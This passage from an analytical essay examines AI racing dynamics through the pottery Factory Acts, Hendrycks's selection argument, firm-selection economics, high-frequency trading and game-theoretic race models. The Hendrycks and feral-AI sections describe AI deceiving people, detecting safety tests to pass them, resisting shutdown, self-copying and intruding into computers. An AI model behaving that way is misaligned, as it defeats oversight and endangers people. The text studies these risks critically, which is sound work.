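Twenty-six pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the government for legislation. They deplored what the work did to children but wrote that they could not prevent it by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Marx dated the petition to early 1863, but it also asked for a commission of inquiry, and one was already at work by then, so the firms may have signed it earlier. Hansard's *bill 55 second reading* records that the minister Henry Bruce told the House of Commons that agreement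 was impossible because only a portion of the employers would have consented.

Each firm could have shortened the working day of the children it employed without a law, much as Sacks suggested the AI companies could slow down. But each firm had many rivals. *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840* describes an inspector's visits to 173 potteries in the district.

The petitioners may also have had less generous motives. Large firms could afford new equipment more easily than small ones, and Marx thought that the Factory Acts hastened the decline of small masters. He also described how cotton manufacturers in Blackburn, when cotton became expensive, agreed to shorten hours for a fixed period that ended in November 1871. The richer firms used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones, which then urged their workers to campaign for a legal nine-hour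 day. Self-interest weakens the evidence that employers were kind, but not the evidence that competition put pressure on them.

Competition was not the only cause of the children's long hours either. Many worked for adult potters, not directly for the firm. Some of these potters did little at the start of the week and made up the time with very long days at the end, keeping the children with them. Bruce thought the men were generally less humane than the masters. The masters said they could not change the habit without risking unrest, which is a problem within a firm rather than between firms.

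Parliament put the potteries under the Factory Acts in 1864. Several local members objected that the bill let children start work at eight if they spent half their time at school. They wanted no children under ten in the potteries. Viscount Ingestre said that the manufacturers had asked for restrictions but not for the Factory Acts. Charles Adderley, another Staffordshire member, supported the bill and described such laws as "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad".

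Pottery manufacturers had complained loudly that the requirements were impossible to meet, but according to Marx, all the supposed obstacles were gone within sixteen months. Firms adopted a better way of preparing liquid clay, and new stoves that saved fuel and ran cooler. The cost of making earthenware did not rise, and exports in 1865 were £138,628 above the average of the previous three years. The export figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because those three years fell during the American Civil War, which probably reduced sales to an important market. But the firms had clearly overestimated what the requirements would cost them once every firm had to comply.

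The potteries are good evidence for race pressure. Firms that said they wanted to protect children, and whose reputations would have gained from doing so, told the government that they could not do it while their rivals were free to carry on as before. The potteries are equally good evidence that the outcome was not inevitable, because a change in the law shortened the children's day even though the same families still owned competing potteries and sold to the same markets.

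Regulation was slow, however. An official inquiry had described the children working in the potteries more than twenty years before the Act, and effective regulation of textiles took half a century. Regulation that slow would come too late for a harm that becomes irreversible within a few years.

The law also applied only in Britain. Some mill owners had argued in the 1840s that they needed to evade the Ten Hours Act to preserve Britain's industrial supremacy. An English inspector reported in 1855 that Prussian factory workers worked at least ten more hours a week than English ones, yet Britain's regulated textile industries grew rapidly from 1853 to 1860. So one country could restrain its industry without losing to a less restrained competitor. But Britain had a large technical lead, and falling behind in textiles threatened its trade rather than its military security.

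### Objections to economic determinism

Politics did much to bring about the Factory Acts. Workers campaigned for them, and many Tories voted for the Ten Hours Act partly to take revenge on the manufacturers who had helped end protection for British grain. A determinist can reply that economic conditions produced the politics. Marx himself wrote that factory legislation was as much "the necessary product of modern industry" as cotton yarn. On that view, the Acts do not refute economic determinism, because the economy determined the law too.

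The reply makes the theory hard to test, as Marx's own examples show. English statutes from the fourteenth century onwards tried to make people work longer, and later ones made them work less. After the revolution of 1848, France introduced a twelve-hour limit for all workers at once, while England introduced limits trade by trade. Industrial capitalism may explain why all these countries eventually argued about hours, but it does not explain which law each one got or when, which is what mattered to children working in drying stoves.

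Law raises a further problem because it is hard to describe an economy without it. In the 1859 preface, Marx called property relations only a legal expression of the relations of production. *The Violence of Abstraction* (Sayer, 1987) connects this remark with a common criticism of the theory. A factory owner's control of the factory seems to consist largely of legal rights. If so, law is part of the economic structure and cannot merely be its effect. Cohen answered by describing the structure in terms of what people are actually able to do, whatever the law says, and explaining the law as a means of securing those powers. This answer is coherent, but it requires accepting that economic power is less secure without suitable laws.

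A softer form of determinism avoids some of these difficulties. MacKenzie cites the critic Raymond Williams, who noted that "to determine" can mean to set limits as well as to compel. In the first sense, competition would limit how far one pottery could shorten its working day, but it would not settle what Parliament did. This view is more plausible, but it no longer includes the claim that people's choices make no difference.

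Other critics stress ideas. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), the sociologist Max Weber argued that Protestant beliefs about work and saving helped to create the outlook on which modern capitalism depended. Even Marx noted that Protestantism helped capitalism to develop by turning most traditional holidays into working days. The usual reply is that ideas spread when they suit economic interests. Either explanation could account for the twenty years between the first inquiry into the potteries and the Act, and the dates alone cannot settle which is right. According to Hansard, the Earl of Shaftesbury, a leading reformer, told the House of Lords in 1863 that the country had not been ripe for such laws before and that "the mind of the country" had since made great progress. Marx attributed the difference to changed social conditions.

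The philosopher Jon Elster objected to Cohen's functional explanations, arguing that the benefits of an arrangement do not explain why it exists unless somebody can show how they brought it about or kept it going. The Factory Acts helped large firms, for instance, but Parliament might have passed them for other reasons. Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism. Naturalists could see that birds had hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, long before Darwin explained how that came about.

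Cohen's reply is reasonable if the pattern has held in many cases, but there have been few transitions from one economic system to another, and each influenced the next. Competition between firms is easier to study because there are many firms and the mechanism is known. An owner may run the mill for twelve hours out of greed, habit or a miscalculation. If longer hours lower costs, mills like that one will take business from the others whatever the owner's reason.

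## Does economic selection favour autonomous AI over humans?

If firms that let AI make their decisions grow faster than the rest, AI will make a growing share of all business decisions, even if no manager changes their mind about using it. This is a selection argument, in which competition spreads the traits that help firms win, whether or not anyone chooses those traits. It could support step 5 of the race premise, that competitors overtake whoever holds back.

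The best-known version of this argument about AI is Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, who also led the work on the "AI Race" chapter, expects competition between companies and between armies to produce AI agents that replace people, deceive them and gather power, even if some developers build safe agents.

### The conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread more than others (differential fitness). These conditions can be met without genes. For example, Google's Chrome browser took users from Internet Explorer, and its design spread further when Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the same underlying technology.

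AI systems easily meet the conditions for selection. They vary because many developers build models and customers adapt them to different jobs. Engineers reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before, even when they train a model from scratch. Customers buy some models more than others.

Hendrycks notes that musical genres and car designs meet the conditions for selection too, so a population can meet them without being dangerous. Meeting them also doesn't show how strong selection is, which for AI depends on how quickly systems change, how many kinds there are and how fiercely their owners compete.

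The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of the conditions, describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a copy and its original. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes made in copying.

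Suppose that half of all AI agents act without human approval (z = 1) and half ask first (z = 0). Those that act without approval leave 1.2 copies each, and those that ask leave one. The first term of the Price equation is then 0.05/1.1, so the share that acts without approval rises from 50 to about 54.5 percent. If developers retrain a tenth of the new autonomous copies to ask first, the second term is about −5.5 percentage points, and the share falls to about 49 percent. So a trait can become rarer while selection favours it, if developers change enough of the copies.

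### Why selfish traits might spread

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of people, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless can count as selfish, and so can one that helps other AIs but not humans. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfishness, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming, because even a cheap, obedient bookkeeping program would be selfish if it put bookkeepers out of work.

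The more worrying traits are deception, resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of power. Hendrycks argues that an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, and so will tend to do better. An agent deeply involved in a company's daily work is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to stay in use. Developers can also reward a model for appearing useful when they cannot tell whether it is. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests, and an AI that detected a safety test could pass in the same way.

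The argument about shutdown is the most convincing, because it holds even if nobody intends the result. Companies already keep old software that would be expensive to replace. The argument about breaking the law is weaker, because breaking the law helps an agent only when it can avoid getting caught or when the profit exceeds the fine, and a government can improve detection and raise fines.

Hendrycks doubts that evolution would produce kind AIs, even though it produced people, who sometimes help others at a cost to themselves. Animals return favours when they can expect something back, but people may have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but AIs would be more closely related to one another than to us.

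Hendrycks argues that competition has already made AI less safe. His evidence is the move from programs with rules that people could read, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that learn for themselves and are hard to inspect. This is weak evidence about competition because the networks were far more capable and could learn many games, so a developer with no rivals would probably have switched too.

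### Breeding or natural selection?

The main objection is that people decide which AI systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development with dog breeding. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders kept aggressive animals from reproducing. Dog breeding met Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks establishes that AI undergoes natural selection in a broad sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts traits that usually come from blind selection in the wild.

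In an appendix, Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argued that developers are nominally in control but must choose whatever keeps them competitive, so the market determines what they select. A developer who breeds a gentler but less useful agent will lose customers to competitors who offer more useful ones.

Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument about dominance. A ruthless market selects for what customers will pay for, and few customers want software that resists being switched off. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI could hide selfish aims from its developers, but note that it would need to have such aims already. To produce those aims, selection would have to make AI gradually more selfish over many generations without prompting developers to correct it.

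Their reply does less to answer the worry about autonomy. A customer who wants cheap work may well prefer an agent that seldom stops to ask permission. Breeding can therefore spread the trait that removes people from decisions, even if every agent is obedient. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill efficiently.

Breeders also make mistakes. For most of history they knew nothing about genes, and Boudry and Friederich mention that potato varieties often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can likewise test only its behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare and catastrophic failures. This is a serious problem, but a developer without competitors could face it too. Competition makes it worse if it shortens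 the testing.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had also objected in an earlier paper that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and some users will select models for their ability to evade filters or attack computers. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred for different ends, and that such variety makes it less likely that all AI will develop the same dangerous trait. This is reassuring about the average system, but less so if one very dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster.

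All of them agree that AI would be dangerous if it went feral, copying itself and competing for resources without human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. They say evolution did not produce this ability, but the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry thinks feral AI is likely to appear at some point, by accident or through malice. Attempts to remove it would favour the copies that were best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

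### How strictly does competition select firms?

Competition among firms might reduce human control even if developers always build obedient AI. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how competition could select firms even if nobody makes good decisions. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are those on that road.

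Similarly, if wages rise, firms that use less labour become more likely to survive, even if no owner changes the number of workers they employ. By the same argument, if the price of AI falls, firms with fewer employees would spread.

But Alchian set a low standard for survival. A firm needs to make a profit, but not the largest possible one, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors. A bank that keeps people in charge of lending can survive as long as what its customers pay covers its costs. AI-run banks threaten its survival only if they push it into a loss by cutting their prices or taking its customers. Whether they do depends on margins, as it did for Marx's mill owners.

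Firms can also succeed by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A few very successful AI-run firms would therefore be little evidence that economic selection favours autonomous AI unless we also knew how many had failed.

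Three years later Milton Friedman made a stronger claim, that selection helps to justify treating firms as if they maximised their returns. Alchian had claimed only that the survivors would be relatively good, as the *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary theories of organisation points out. The classic criticism of such arguments is *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* by Sidney Winter (1964). Winter argued that selection requires something to persist. If a firm does well by accident and then changes its methods, its success does nothing to spread the methods that worked. Selection also requires profitable firms to expand, but some owners keep the money instead. Winter and Richard Nelson later built these ideas into *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, which treats firms as having capabilities and decision rules that last for some time.

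AI meets the requirement for persistence unusually well. A good manager eventually retires and is hard to imitate, but a company can run the same AI agent in a thousand offices. But its rivals can often buy that agent too. In that case, no firm gains a lasting advantage and few firms close, even though people make fewer decisions at all of them. Firms can therefore change rapidly on the inside even when selection among them is weak.

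### The size of the advantage

How quickly selection works depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose AI-run firms produce 10 percent of output and all other firms grow by 5 percent a year. If AI-run firms grow by g a year, the ratio of their output to that of the others after t years is (1/9) × ((1 + g)/1.05)ᵗ. They produce half of total output when this ratio reaches 1, which takes t = ln 9 / ln((1 + g)/1.05) years.

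| Growth of AI-run firms | Years until they produce half | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% a year | 232 | 11% | 12% |
| 10% a year | 47 | 15% | 22% |
| 20% a year | 16 | 30% | 62% |
| 50% a year | 6 | 80% | 99% |

If AI-run firms grew by 10 percent a year, a country would have decades to notice the change and pass a law. After a delay of twenty years, about as long as children working in the potteries waited for legal protection, these firms would produce 22 percent of output at that rate, but nearly all of it if they grew by 50 percent a year.

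Firms can grow even as their share of output falls. In the 10 percent case, by the time AI-run firms reach half of output, the other firms have grown tenfold. Their owners might be content even though AI makes half the economy's decisions.

The table's least realistic assumption is that no firm switches between human and AI management. Alchian thought that firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and that this imitation serves the function of heredity. If AI-run firms grow by only 10 percent a year, but a tenth of the remaining output also comes under AI management each year, they reach half of output in about five years instead of 47. Most of that increase in share comes from managers' decisions to switch, so it could slow quickly if managers became disappointed with the results or a law forbade switching.

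Nobody has measured g for a whole economy, and it is unlikely to stay constant. AI-run firms might grow quickly at first by taking the easiest work and then struggle with tasks that require trust, legal responsibility or physical presence. They might also grow faster as AI improves.

### What could remove the advantage?

Hendrycks proposes remedies for individual AIs and for the competition between them. Developers could train an AI to weigh several moral theories, as a parliament weighs the views of its members. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and use other AIs to inspect a model's internal workings for signs of deception. A coalition of AIs and people, which Hendrycks calls an AI Leviathan, could restrain any AI that tried to seize power. Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI, to avoid giving it legal rights for several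 decades, and to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures".

A conscience or a moral parliament may make an AI slower or less profitable. By Hendrycks's own argument, rivals who leave it out would then gain customers, unless a law required everyone to include it. In the growth example, a law could lower g towards 5 percent without banning AI-run firms, by making them pay for the harm they cause or requiring human approval for certain decisions. If both kinds of firm grew at the same rate, their shares would stop changing.

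This answer assumes that governments remain able and willing to pass such a law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that they may not. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without any hostile system or sudden breakthrough. Governments now have a reason to listen to their citizens because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work and generated most of the revenue. Companies that profited from AI would also have more money to spend on opposing restrictions.

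The argument holds despite Boudry and Friederich's objection, because it works even if every AI is completely obedient. The danger comes from what the owners ask for and from how little they need everyone else. The argument also implies that there is less time to change the rules than the table suggests, because a law might be easy to pass when AI-run firms have 15 percent of output and very hard when they have 60 percent.

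The argument's weak point is its assumption that people would not resist losing their influence. People could still vote for some time after losing their jobs, and mass unemployment would give them a strong motive to do so. Jedlička similarly objects that such scenarios leave out political resistance. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself calls for regulation, international coordination and new research to strengthen human influence, so it presents the loss as a risk rather than a certainty.

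### A market too fast for people

High-frequency trading is an example of competition decided by speed. When news changes the value of a share, offers at the old price stay on the exchange for a moment. Fast traders try to buy or sell at that price while the firms that made the offers try to cancel them. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first. Economists call profiting from these delays latency arbitrage.

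*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data show only the winner, but these messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they also reveal the losers. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages and covered all shares in the FTSE 350 index on 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

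Trading firms raced each other to trade the shares of each FTSE 100 company about once a minute. These races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. A person needs around a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long, so any firm that required a person to approve each order would lose every race.

The average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can move. But Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and that eliminating them would reduce the cost of prompt trading by 17 percent. About $5 billion a year was at stake in share trading worldwide, though that estimate is extrapolated from a few weeks of data from one country's market.

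This is good evidence that competition can exclude human approval from an activity. Each trading firm has a reason to be faster than the others, and investors as a whole pay for it. But about four-fifths of trading volume took place outside the races. A pension fund that trades slowly pays a small extra cost and carries on, so competition did not force every investor to become a high-frequency trader. The races also depend on a rule that exchanges process messages in order of arrival. An exchange that collected orders for a short time and matched them together would remove most of the benefit of being a few millionths of a second faster.

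Regulators mostly accepted automated trading and put limits on it. The European Union's MiFID II rules, in force since January 2018, require firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. In 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved IEX, an exchange that delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to reduce the advantage of speed. Neither measure brought back human approval of individual trades.

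### Do firms take people out, and put them back?

Saving microseconds matters in few other tasks, so companies that use AI agents have more choice about how closely to supervise them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that people with more experience of its coding agent were more likely to let it run without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often. They still supervised the agent, but more loosely, by watching and stepping in rather than checking every step. Competition need not explain the change, since approving dozens of harmless commands is tedious even for a programmer with no competitors.

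Firms sometimes return work to people after giving it to AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality. The reversal was partial, since Klarna kept the assistant, and the company made it for commercial reasons rather than because a rule required it.

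Klarna's experience fits Alchian's account of trial and error, in which firms try things and keep what is profitable. But poor service shows up quickly in complaints and lost customers. An agent that works well for years before making one disastrous mistake would look like a success until then, and other firms would already have copied it.

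## When do models of a safety race predict that rivals cut corners?

Economic selection can spread a risky practice that nobody planned. In game theory, by contrast, rivals think ahead, and each pursues its own interests while expecting the others to do the same. Models of AI races give different predictions about when rivals cut corners, mostly because they are built on different assumptions about the danger, the prize and what happens after the first move.

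### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A fast firm beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. A careful winner causes no accidents, but if a fast firm wins, both firms bear an expected accident cost of x. The expected cost is the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10 percent chance of losing 200 counts as 20.

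If both firms are careful, each expects 50. If only one is fast, it has an 80 percent chance of winning and expects 80 − 0.8x, where x is the accident cost when a fast firm wins. Its careful rival bears the same accident cost and expects 20 − 0.8x. If both are fast, a fast firm is certain to win, so each expects 50 − x. The table shows these payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
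| Be careful | 50 | 20 − 0.8x |
| Be fast | 80 − 0.8x | 50 − x |

Against a careful rival, a firm does better by being fast if 80 − 0.8x is more than 50, or x is below 37.5. Against a fast rival, it does better by being fast if 50 − x is more than 20 − 0.8x, or x is below 150. The second threshold is much higher because a firm that is careful while its rival is fast gives up 30 in expected winnings but avoids only a fifth of the accident cost.

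When x is between 0 and 37.5, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At x = 20, for instance, both move fast and each gets 30 instead of 50. Between 37.5 and 150, they are in an assurance game, so each wants to do whatever its rival does. Above 150, caution is best whatever the rival does.

In an assurance game, the trust a firm needs in its rival depends on the danger. A firm that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p should be careful if p is above (30 − 0.2x)/(0.6x). This threshold is two-thirds when x is 50 and one-sixth when x is 100.

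The firms may also disagree about x. Suppose one puts it at 20 and the other at 100, and each knows what the other thinks. The confident firm will be fast whatever its rival does. The worried firm would have been careful alongside a careful rival, but it now does better by being fast too, although it expects to lose 50. If the worried firm put x at 200, it would stay careful and probably lose to the confident firm. So one confident competitor can be enough to produce the result the race premise predicts. Evidence about the danger could therefore do more good than a promise, if it changed the confident firm's mind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers set their own probability of doom.

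Only a company's own losses count towards x. An accident may cause a loss of 1,000 to the public but only 20 to the company. The companies are then in a prisoner's dilemma, even though everyone else would clearly prefer caution.

### What if speed or first place is worth less?

The result depends on the other figures as much as on x. If a fast firm beat a careful one only 55 percent of the time, the prisoner's dilemma would end when x reached about 9, and above about 11 caution would be best whatever the rival did. If a reputation for safety attracted enough customers to cancel the advantage of speed, no firm would have a reason to cut corners.

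In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, skimping on safety to gain speed helps less as uncertainty about the technology grows, because luck plays a larger part in who wins. If the states are equally matched and only one races, its chance of winning under their formula is 73 percent when the uncertainty parameter is 0.15, but only 54 percent when the parameter is 1.

The example also assumes that the winner takes everything. If the winner got 70 and the loser 30, the prisoner's dilemma would end at 15 instead of 37.5, and caution would always be best above 60 instead of 150.

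In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, doubted that the first company to enter a market always has a large advantage. A later company can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the regulations are clear. But the first company can hire scarce researchers, buy up scarce hardware and make it hard for customers to switch. They therefore described their analysis as covering pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

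### More rivals, more hostility and more information

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

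A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the winner's AI has to work. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, because no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

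Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when each knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, so capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Probability of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
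| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk of disaster, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, information about capabilities can raise it too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 permits a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

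One exception is that more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams but 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take safety risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Another exception is that public information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low.

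A newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the usual result about the number of competitors. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms devote more to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if somebody builds it. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In the two-firm example, each firm likewise expects a loss when both are fast and x is between 50 and 150.

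Both models suggest that mergers could make a race safer. But a single developer would not necessarily be safe enough, because a company with no rivals can still ignore harm to the public.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that safety research can backfire. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it has learned more, it can also choose a weaker version it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster for both states. A state that waits long enough to master the technology can win without risking disaster, but its rival may win first.

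Victory is worth 0, defeat −e and a disaster −1, where e is the enmity between the states and is less than 1, so both prefer losing to a disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, neither state waits. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can be content to wait. Above about 20 percent, both can, and if the state that is behind catches up, they use only the weaker version.

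If engineers reduce the risk of each use from 21 to 16 percent and the example's other figures stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent, because the states no longer wait. This happens even if they settle on the least dangerous outcome that their self-interest allows. Further safety improvements lower the total risk again, since neither state can become more reckless than it already is.

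Stafford and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons. Major powers have been reluctant to deploy them without a person in control, partly because the weapons might kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. Partial progress on reliability could persuade a government to use them while the risk was still large. But when states are hostile enough to use their most powerful weapons anyway, making those weapons safer reduces the danger.

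Catching up can also make a race safer. If enmity is high and a less advanced weapon has a fair chance of winning, a state that is behind will gamble on it. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it takes less risk. But a state that is far behind, or not very hostile, has little reason to gamble until it gets closer, so the danger grows as it catches up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, when everyone's capability is public, a smaller lead always leaves the leader less room for safety.

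In both models, more hostility between rivals either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. Stafford and colleagues think, for example, that Britain would hardly sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

### Races without a finish line

Many models assume that someone wins the race once and for all. AI companies have so far kept releasing new systems and overtaking one another, which gives each repeated chances to respond to the others.

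In the two-firm example, suppose x is 20 and the firms compete repeatedly. Each firm is careful until the other is fast, and then is fast forever. A firm that goes fast first gains 14 once, because it gets 64 instead of 50, but loses 20 in every later round. Caution is therefore in both firms' interest if the chance of another round is always above about 41 percent. A prisoner's dilemma that leads firms to cut corners in a single race need not do so when they compete over many rounds.

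*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of such a rivalry. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own constant rate, slower than full speed. Only once a firm's AI is ahead of safety research can a disaster happen, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

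If the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety research, the outcome depends on α, the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits; β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them; and g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. When the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing (keeping level with safety research). When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing forever no longer is. Between these two thresholds, both are possible, much as in an assurance game.

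Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and safety research moves at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then risks of about 5 and 10 percent a year. Most people would be horrified by a 4 percent chance of disaster every year, but profit-maximising firms in this example would still race. This is one of the better arguments for the race premise, because the firms see the danger clearly and can respond to each other at any time.

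Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms that pace themselves by it give up less growth. At 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs in the example fall to about 2 and 4 percent. This is consistent with Stafford and colleagues' result, because safety research in their model makes a reckless act less dangerous and so more tempting, while here it lets firms advance further without any risk.

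Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that use a new model internally for a fixed time before releasing it, so rivals find out late. If the yearly risk in the example is 6 percent and firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, pacing survives only if a firm's progress stays hidden for no more than about two years. At a risk of 5.5 percent, the limit is about one year.

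Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals usually increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety only once. Seeing a close rival gives them a reason to hurry, and they have no later chance to reward restraint or punish a breach. Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for companies that release AI models every few months. Armstrong's may still apply to a final push to build a system that would end the competition.

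The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. If their owners also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Both this model and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats the race to AGI as a contest between two identical players, assume that safety knowledge grows at a rate nobody in the race chooses. They therefore can't show whether competition would leave safety research short of money and staff, which is one of the main worries about real races.

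### What makes restraint more likely?

Askell and colleagues named five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, meaning that each maintains an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. Four correspond to the entries in the table for two firms. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from joint caution, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or lose more when everyone is reckless. The fifth is greater trust, meaning that each company thinks the other is more likely to cooperate.

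Trust and incentives reinforce each other, since a fine that makes recklessness less profitable also gives each company more reason to expect caution from the other. In the two-firm example with x at 20, a fine of less than 14 for being fast leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. A fine between 14 and 26 turns it into an assurance game, and a larger one makes caution best whatever the rival does. A government can therefore make restraint possible without removing the whole advantage of speed, but it must detect violations and apply the rule to both firms.

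Liability for accidents also increases x, but only up to the point at which the company goes bankrupt. Askell and colleagues noted that a company that can't pay for damage above a certain amount may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more. They also thought that lawsuits and customer complaints would do little if AI improved in a sudden leap, because these remedies work only after something has gone wrong.

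Companies can set their own rules too. Askell and colleagues compared the US nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with a chemical industry programme, Responsible Care. People generally consider the nuclear body more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

Real companies may also disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. A laboratory that shortens its tests from six months to four may say its methods have improved. In a repeated game, a rival that mistakes this for cheating could start a race that neither wanted, so some willingness to forgive is useful.

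*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: the contest itself, the risk that a firm imposes on others, and discounting, which means valuing profits less the later they arrive. Ending the contest would not remove every reason to hurry, because a company with no competitors could still prefer earlier profits.

### How people and AI models play

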